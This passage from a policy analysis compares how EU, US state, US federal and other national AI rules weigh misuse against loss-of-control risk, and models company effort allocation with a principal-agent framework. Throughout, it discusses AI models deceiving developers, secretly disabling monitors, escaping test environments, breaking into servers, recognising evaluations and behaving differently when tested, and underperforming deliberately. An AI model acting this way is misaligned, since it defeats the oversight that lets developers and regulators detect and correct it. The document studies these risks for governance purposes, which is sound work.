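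The framework's thresholds suit misuse better than loss of control, for the same reason as the risk tiers in the EU Code. A company must define thresholds for *capabilities* that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the act never mentions propensities. The company could therefore meet this duty without checking how often its model tries to get around its overseers.

The tenth subject is the clearest loss-of-control duty in the act. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This duty would have little use if models always obeyed, although an employee could still misuse an unreleased model that had no filters yet. The company must also review its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or decides to use one "extensively" internally. The EU Code instead ties the deadline for the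 full assessment to the date a model goes on the market. SB 53 does not define "extensively", so a week-long trial of forty copies might not qualify, though ten thousand copies writing a company's training code surely would.

Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the final amendments. Outsiders can therefore compare what companies publish about a released model, but not the assessments of internal use, where much of the loss-of-control work should appear.

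A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The requirement covers both loss-of-control and misuse risk, but it applies only to models that the company makes available to others, so a company could use a model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

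Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the act requires transparency from laboratories that had not followed best practice. If the act has led companies to do more work on either risk, the increase should be easiest to see at those that published least before 2026.

The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This prohibition and the whistleblower protections apply to both misuse and loss of control. The whistleblower protections may matter more for loss of control, because fewer people are likely to notice it. Victims and police may notice when criminals misuse a released model, but perhaps only a dozen employees will ever know if an internal agent switches off its monitor.

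Those employees may not qualify for the act's protection, which covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds the disabled monitor while fixing a storage fault might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed eligibility. For staff who qualify, the protection is fairly strong. A large developer must offer them an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. If a worker shows that protected activity contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

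### Promises in place of tests

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own approach to each risk and then follow that description. The law does not prescribe any test or safeguard for either risk, so a developer need not run a virology exam, filter biology questions, or test whether its model will sabotage a monitor.

The legal force of the act therefore depends on what each company promises. Suppose one company commits in its framework to run a sabotage test before any model may edit training code, while another commits to "consider risks from internal use as appropriate". If neither runs the test, only the first has clearly broken the law. OpenAI has been accused under SB 53 of not following its own framework. A company can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

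This arrangement tends to preserve a company's existing balance between the two risks. If a developer's framework makes twelve specific commitments on biological weapons and one vague commitment on loss of control, the state could enforce the twelve but probably not the one. The legislature did not choose that ratio, and a company with the opposite priorities could reverse it.

California's statute leaves open how much detail a framework needs. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report that researchers from GovAI helped to write, lists this among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years, along with which companies to cover and how to triage incident reports. Requiring more detail would probably expose weak work on loss of control sooner than weak work on misuse. A company can name its test and pass mark for virology today, but it might have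 to admit that it has neither for sabotage. However, companies might respond to a demand for detail by committing to whatever they can already measure, which would favour work on misuse over work on loss of control.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies choose their own tests. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That argument is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. If a legislature had required a specific test for deceptive models in 2025, newer models might now be able to detect that they were being tested.

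SB 53 is weak on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the act gives it no right to enter a company, inspect its logs or rerun its tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) finds no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The act's text supports that reading over the Carnegie report's, which describes SB 53 as giving government bodies the power to verify what companies claim. False claims about internal monitoring are harder to catch than false claims about misuse filters, because any outside researcher with an account can try to get past a filter, while testing internal monitoring requires the company's permission.

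The penalty is the same for both risks. Only the attorney general can sue, and may seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish a transparency report violates the act but faces no fine under it.

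### Critical safety incidents

Developers of every size must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. The act defines four categories:

| What happened | Harm the definition requires | Which risk it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration of them | Death or bodily injury | Shared, since the intruder can be a person or a model |
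| A catastrophic risk materialised | Harm, apparently on the scale of the definition of catastrophic risk | Either |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control only |
| A model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Loss of control only |

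California's incident definitions clearly cover loss of control more than misuse, since two of the four categories concern only loss of control and none concerns only misuse. The difference is largest for near misses. A developer would have nothing to report if its model helped a terrorist with most of the work on a nerve agent and the police arrested him in time. But it might have to file a report within 15 days if the model secretly disabled its monitor during ordinary work, even if this did no damage.

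The deception category has two limits. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is sensible because companies would otherwise have to report tests that worked as intended. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act does not specify how large an increase is material, and the developer is the first to judge whether, for example, a falsified log entry meets this test.

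The categories also exclude much serious conduct. If an agent breaks into another company's servers and copies a database, but nobody is injured, the incident is not a reportable loss of control. The damage would probably have to exceed $1 billion for it to count as a catastrophic risk that materialized. The incident would count as deception only if the agent had also deceived its own developer. The agent break-ins of 2026 tested these limits.

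The 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Neither deadline starts if the developer never discovers the incident. Developers that read their agents' logs carefully will find more to report, so the duty could discourage the monitoring on which it depends. In a related criticism, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reports easier to file. They also point out that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead investigators.

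From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Developers must state whether an incident involved internal use, so the office can count those incidents separately, but the act does not require it to publish that count.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

Illinois's law defines the three routes to catastrophic risk and the four categories of incident in almost the same words as California's, so it doesn't cover help to a human hacker either. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the Illinois definitions are also very close to those in New York's amended RAISE Act. The main differences are in timing, audits and the agencies in charge.

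| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |
| Agency that monitors incidents | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
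| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The incident categories matter more for loss of control than for misuse, so the shorter deadline does too. Seventy-two hours is very little time to work out whether a model deceived its developer or merely malfunctioned. In Illinois, the period begins when the developer learns enough to hold a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company cannot wait for its investigation to end. A company could hire people who can read an agent's records quickly, and they would be useful even if it never had to report an incident to the state.

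The audit is Illinois's largest addition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies Illinois as the first state to require one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a large developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the act's framework and disclosure duties. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and gets access to unredacted documents. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material deviation from the rules. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

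An auditor of this kind can establish that a company skipped a sabotage test it promised in its framework, but has no clear mandate to say that the framework should have included one. The audit would therefore give companies more reason to keep their promises on either risk, and it could be most valuable for internal monitoring, which outsiders otherwise cannot see. If a company's framework addressed one risk much more than the other, the audit would do little to correct the imbalance.

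Illinois also raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for each repeat violation. From January 2027, large developers must pay a share of the agency's costs and file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts. The fine for filing late is $1,000 a day. None of these provisions is specific to loss of control or misuse. Between January 2027 and January 2028, Illinois will require developers to report incidents but not to have a framework. The reporting duty is the part of the law most concerned with loss of control, while the framework duty lets each company decide how to balance the two risks.

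Matias and Zhang also object to New York's computing-power threshold, which they argue cannot account for AI agents. They think better criteria would include a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the setting in which it works. These criteria are much more closely related to the causes of loss of control than to the causes of misuse. A model of modest size with access to a company's payment system could do more unprompted harm than a much larger model that only answers questions, and still fall below the threshold in all three states.

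### The vetoed bill and the proposals of November 2026

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further than SB 53 on shutdown and audits. Before training a model, developers would have had to build in the ability to shut it down completely, a safeguard mainly against loss of control that SB 53 does not contain. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's other main provisions were risk assessments and reasonable safeguards before release, third-party audits, a ban on releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and a new Board of Frontier Models to oversee it all. Newsom agreed in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he did not accept the bill's approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank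 CSIS, describes the same pattern across the states, where the heaviest bills on frontier models failed and more moderate ones became law.

Newsom has since moved back toward some of those ideas. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations from a state report. The state would take over setting baseline standards from the companies. Developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and release, as well as verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

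Independent testing would address both risks, while the shutdown, containment and self-improvement proposals mainly address loss of control. The governor's office presented the proposals as a response to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Industry opposition may be weaker than it was to SB 1047. In August, OpenAI called for amendments that would expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

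The recommendations are not yet law, so they could have affected budgets only at companies that expect them to pass. California has already enacted two narrower measures. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither prescribes a test for loss of control, but mandatory testing would need people qualified to do it.

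## US federal release controls and the rules of other countries

California's law does not let any official hold back a model, and Congress has not created such a power for AI. The federal government still restricted access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in June 2026. The public evidence suggests that concern about misuse motivated both restrictions. A voluntary accord in September was the first of the year's main federal measures to address models that act against their developers' intentions.

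### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the later federal measures to that announcement. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

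The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. Most of the remaining provisions concern defence against hackers. They include a clearinghouse for software flaws, better security tools for rural hospitals and community banks, and tougher prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers.

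The order doesn't mention loss of control, misalignment or biological weapons. A model that could design a pathogen but not hack would fall below the threshold. The benchmark is somewhat relevant to loss of control, because an agent needs hacking skill to break out of a secure test environment. But the benchmark, like the EU Code's risk tiers, measures a model's capabilities, not how often it tries to use them.

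The order, by its own terms, creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In a letter of September 9, published by ARI (2026), a coalition urged the president to release it. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The framework may include a loss-of-control test that the order lacks, but this cannot be checked until the text is public.

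### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement came in a June 12 letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by taking both models offline. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

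The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so the main account of its concerns comes from Anthropic. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the company said officials were worried about reported ways to jailbreak the models. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them.

The design of the measure fits that account. It restricted users by nationality, which makes some sense against a foreign hacker with a jailbreak but little against a misaligned model, which would be just as dangerous in the hands of Americans, including Anthropic's own engineers. The probable legal basis also suggests that the concern was misuse. According to Just Security, it was likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs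 a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. If they are right, the episode is weak evidence of which risk officials took more seriously. Other developers would still have noticed that a jailbreak was enough of a reason, or a pretext, to take a product off the market.

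The letter was binding, and the law firm Spencer Fane notes that violating it carried criminal penalties. The firm regards the case as a precedent for pulling a commercial model over a jailbreak that also works on other models. The letter's legal basis was less certain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick had stretched laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model.

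The department first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. It ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards by then. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

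If the new safeguards were aimed at jailbreaks, as seems likely, this is fairly direct evidence that government action made a developer do more work on misuse. It is not evidence that work on loss of control fell, because the people who built the safeguards could have come from a product team or already been working on jailbreaks.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the administration itself would decide who got access at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8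 that the administration had cleared a broad release.

The think tank's quotation from OpenAI's announcement does not identify a risk, so the government's motive is harder to establish than in Anthropic's case, but the remedy hints that the concern was misuse. The June order gives trusted partners early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A bank, for example, could use the model to find flaws in its own software before criminals had the same tool. Restricting access to trusted partners does much less to reduce loss-of-control risk. Choosing a bank carefully would not keep the model from breaking into another bank's network on its own, unless the chosen bank also monitored the model unusually well.

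The step was formally voluntary, since OpenAI faced no published order and no stated penalty. The Center for American Progress calls the system "voluntary" in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. This is probably right, although the think tank persistently criticizes the administration and its article has the same author as the one in Lawfare. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank with very different politics from the Center's, also warns that vetting models before release would give a president great leverage over developers.

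A developer preparing its next model has good reason to take such a request seriously, because a delayed release can be expensive. It also has a rough idea of what officials will examine, since the June order specifies cyber capabilities and the Anthropic case centered on jailbreaks. Neither episode gave developers a reason to run better tests for deception.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

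The accord covers more than the June order does. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and after release. The risks include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An agent that broke into a server without being told to would violate this commitment, even if no human intended harm. Mascellino connects the wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

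This covers only part of loss of control, because a model could falsify its test results or resist being shut down without entering a system it was not supposed to. The general commitment to monitor alignment could include such behaviour, but each company decides what to look for.

Three more layers of oversight are supposed to check the controls: an internal team, an independent outside auditor and a committee of independent board members. The accord originally set no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

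| Date | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

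The White House statement links the controls to the "alignment of models around critical areas" and to preventing unexpected access to systems, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. So the first federal deadlines for safety work concern loss of control at least as much as misuse. But a company could meet the December deadlines by signing a contract, forming a team and publishing a plan. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies write the minimum standards themselves.

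The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters it was morally binding. The threat of another export-control letter may pressure companies to comply, though officials have not publicly linked such a letter to the accord. A company could also accidentally make its promises enforceable by copying them into the framework that California requires it to follow.

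### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the safety duty mentions neither loss of control nor misuse, so if a developer neglected one of them, the ministry could rely only on the general word "risk". The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The country's AI Safety Institute studies loss of control, but its research does not in itself create obligations for developers.

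China has much stronger control over releases and uses it mainly for other purposes. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures ban content that incites subversion or undermines national unity, and include rules on discrimination and personal data. The James Madison Institute calls this a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. The institute mentions China only to warn the US government against licensing, but its description fits the registration system reasonably well. The process would be much more likely to reject a chatbot that criticised the Communist Party than one that could deceive its developer.

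China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, names loss of control as a risk and makes preventing it one of its guiding principles. It also covers misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so it carries no penalty for developers who ignore either risk.

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models, although its government promised in 2024 to place requirements on the companies developing the most powerful ones. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The institute works on misuse and also studies loss of control, for example by testing whether models could copy themselves or get around monitoring. It cannot compel a company to provide a model or to delay a release. Its access could also depend on the US government, if the secret US framework limits what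 American developers may share with foreign governments.

### The grounds for holding back a model

The known cases of governments using their power over model releases mostly concern misuse, with Chinese content control as a separate category. The Anthropic case is the clearest example of action over misuse. The GPT-5.6 case is probably another, but the evidence is thinner. There is no public sign that officials in either case acted because a model might escape its developer's control.

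The distinction between misuse and loss of control arguably matters little for the June benchmark, because officials were worried about models that hack well, and such models are dangerous whether a person or the model starts the attack. But the government then controlled who could use the models, which suggests it was more concerned about misuse. If it had been worried about the models' own behaviour, it would have had more reason to ask how Anthropic supervised them internally, or to require tests of how they acted when apparently unobserved.

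The pattern rests on two cases from a single month. The accord shows that the administration's concerns had broadened by September, but it added loss of control to a list of promises, while the year's only binding federal order to withdraw a model concerned jailbreaks. Developers deciding what to fix before their next launch have seen the government act on a weak filter, but have not yet seen it stop a launch over a misaligned model.

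## Why equal duties could still favour work on misuse

The EU Code requires companies to assess loss of control separately, and California's incident categories cover it more fully than misuse. These rules could still lead a company to shift effort toward work on misuse, if regulators can check that work more easily. The argument comes from economics, where it helps explain why employers often avoid paying people for results.

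### The multitask model

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use the example of schoolteachers, who are supposed to teach basic skills and encourage curiosity and creative thinking. Standardised exams measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure the rest. If a school ties pay to exam scores, teachers may put more work into basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Critics of these schemes preferred a fixed salary, and the model shows when a fixed salary is better.

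An agent (the teacher) divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The principal (the school) benefits from both tasks but observes only the first, through a measure x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error. The wage is αx + β, so α is the pay for each unit of x. The agent adds effort to the first task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. If both tasks draw on the same time and energy, effort on the first makes effort on the second more costly, so raising α lowers t₂.

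The best reward for the measured task is then:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the school's benefit from slightly more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task makes extra effort on the other harder. r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. When the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive and the school should pay less for exam results than they are worth on their own. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more. If effort is completely interchangeable between the tasks and the school wants some of both, the best α is zero, which means a fixed salary.

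Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to do some work without extra pay, so a fixed salary can work. AI companies likewise have their own reasons to work on loss-of-control risk.

In AI regulation, the developer is the agent, the regulator is the principal, and the two tasks are work on misuse and work on loss of control. The developer's reward is avoiding a fine, a delayed launch or an investigation. The comparison is loose because a company, unlike a teacher with limited hours, can hire more people, and because a regulator can require a minimum amount of work as well as penalise bad results.

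### An example with 100 units of effort

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100 units of safety effort and spends m on misuse and l on loss of control. Its benefit is a√m + b√l, where a and b represent how strong its reasons are to care about each kind of work. The square roots mean that each extra unit helps less than the one before. The best split is m : l = a² : b².

Before any law, the company cares equally about both risks, so a = b = 1 and it spends 50 units on each. A law then adds the same pressure, 1, for each risk, but the regulator can fully observe the results of misuse work and cannot observe those of loss-of-control work. So a = 1 + 1 = 2 and b = 1 + 0 = 1. The split becomes 4 : 1, with 80 units for misuse and 20 for loss of control. Spending on loss of control falls even though the law treats both risks equally and the company's own concern about loss of control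 has not changed.

### How well regulators can measure each risk

The strongest evidence that misuse is easier to measure comes from hacking. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe a method that breaks an attack into steps, assigns a probability to each and combines them to estimate the total risk. For hacking, analysts can take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods, and the probabilities from decades of records on real attacks. For loss of control, they write, "every stage of this pipeline breaks down". There is no agreed list of steps, no catastrophic case to count, and no mature test of what models tend to do.

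The contrast is probably weaker for biological weapons, because there is also little history from which to estimate how often an AI-assisted attack would succeed. But companies have a fairly settled set of defences against biological misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a taxonomy of these safeguards that compliance teams can work from.

The case that a model is under control is usually a long argument. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) sets out Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that its assessment found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and that its limited ability to reason secretly or plan far ahead would make serious sabotage very difficult under the existing monitoring. A regulator would have to judge each claim, and finding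 no evidence of dangerous goals means little if the model could have hidden them. Checking whether a filter stops 98% of a set of dangerous requests is much simpler.

Testing a model's intentions also poses a more basic difficulty. If two models behave perfectly in 10,000 tests, but one behaves well only in situations that resemble tests, their results will be identical. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument formally. The model does not need to be certain that it is being tested, because its behaviour can depend on any consistent difference between tests and real work, such as the structure of the prompts. The argument applies whether the model is deceiving its testers or has learned habits that do not carry over to other settings.

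Models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores do not show whether models would consider the question without being asked during ordinary work.

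Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing a model's awareness of the test reliably increased misbehaviour, so some of its good conduct had depended on that awareness. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. The two findings are compatible if models also recognise tests without saying so.

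For a regulator, doubt about the results may be almost as damaging as proof that they are wrong. The second of these papers also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. A LessWrong post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, describes what appears to be the same case and names the evaluator as Apollo Research. More realistic tests may only partly solve the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the relevant dangers arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably do not yet have, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it is given such a job.

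Misuse tests can also be unreliable if the model detects signs that it is being tested, because it might then deliberately underperform or refuse harmful requests more often. A separate filter is less affected, because it screens requests whether or not the model detects a test.

The measurement gap is much smaller for containing a model than for understanding its intentions. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, which an inspector can check from account settings. An inspector can also determine whether an agent can edit its own monitor. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents describe access controls and sandboxes in some detail but do not name who is responsible for catastrophic risk assessments. An inspector could ask developers who that is. So a rule that rewards measurable work might also shift effort within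 loss-of-control work, from research on why models misbehave toward restrictions on what they can do.

The legal phrase "state of the art" adds to the difference because it requires more where good methods exist. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the phrase to a principle from safety regulation that companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The paper also proposes adjusting duties to the severity and uncertainty of a risk, which could justify requiring more work on loss of control even while methods are poor.

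### What others have argued about regulation

No published work seems to have made the full argument about the EU Code or the state laws. The closest is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which examines how reputation, regulation and commercial usefulness might influence each area of safety research. It argues that research on models' tendency to seek power is "not directly amenable to regulation", because seeking power covers many legal and acceptable activities. Companies have a clearer regulatory reason to develop safety evaluations, since governments increasingly ask for them. They also have a clearer reason to develop unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, since showing that a model has lost its knowledge of bioweapons could help persuade an official that it is safe.

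Delaney and colleagues also suggest that regulation can discourage research on misalignment. If a company builds a deceptive model to study it, the results might encourage new rules or help a court find the company negligent after an accident. Research on misuse filters carries less of this risk, although a company that documents how criminals get past its filters could face it too.

Their analysis suggests that regulation could also favour some work on loss of control. They expect possible rules on explainable decisions to encourage interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could help detect deception. Their count of 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, shows no clear lean toward either risk. Unlearning accounted for 3% of the papers and power-seeking for 4%. The count ends before any of the EU or state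 duties began, so it can serve only as a baseline.

In criticising the first draft of the Code, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that companies would prioritise whatever risks it named. CDT objected that the draft favoured severe but poorly evidenced dangers over more immediate harms to fundamental rights. If CDT is right about companies, naming loss of control should draw effort toward it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also presents the Code's treatment of loss of control and model propensities as an advance on existing practice.

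*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that social measures, including mandatory risk assessments and clearer liability, rarely reduce one risk at the expense of the other. This is plausible as a claim about the amount of risk, since stronger filters seldom make a model more likely to deceive. But it doesn't cover how a company with a fixed number of specialists divides their time between the two risks.

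### When the pull weakens or reverses

The result of 80 units to 20 depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Each row below the second changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---:|---:|
| No law | 50 | 50 |
| The law rewards results, and the regulator sees only those for misuse | 80 | 20 |
| The regulator sees loss-of-control results half as well | 64 | 36 |
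| The regulator sees both equally well | 50 | 50 |
| Legal pressure is a tenth as strong | 55 | 45 |
| The company's own concern about loss of control is twice as strong | 50 | 50 |
| The company has no concern of its own about loss of control | 100 | 0 |
| The company can buy more effort at a constant cost | 200 | 50 |
| The law requires at least 40 units for each risk instead of rewarding results | 50 | 50 |
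| Fear of an unclear duty adds 2 to the weight on loss of control | 31 | 69 |

The strength of the legal pressure matters as much as the quality of the tests. California's maximum fine is small for a large developer, so the row with weak pressure may be closer to California's situation. A government that can delay a launch exerts much more pressure.

A company's own concern can also change quickly, and in the example, doubling it cancels the pull completely. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, argues that commercial reasons to invest in safety became much stronger after an AI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The post also warns about people who chase "legible safety metrics" without fixing the real problem. This is the multitask problem inside the company.

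The safety budget can also grow. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research, with shares of 45%, 50% and 5% in the reference case. Computing power for extra safety work can come from either of the two larger shares. In the table, a company that can expand at a constant cost quadruples its misuse work without cutting work on loss of control, though loss of control's share of safety work still falls to 20%. But computing power is easier to move than expertise. If only a few people know how to test agents for sabotage, a larger budget may not prevent competition for their time.

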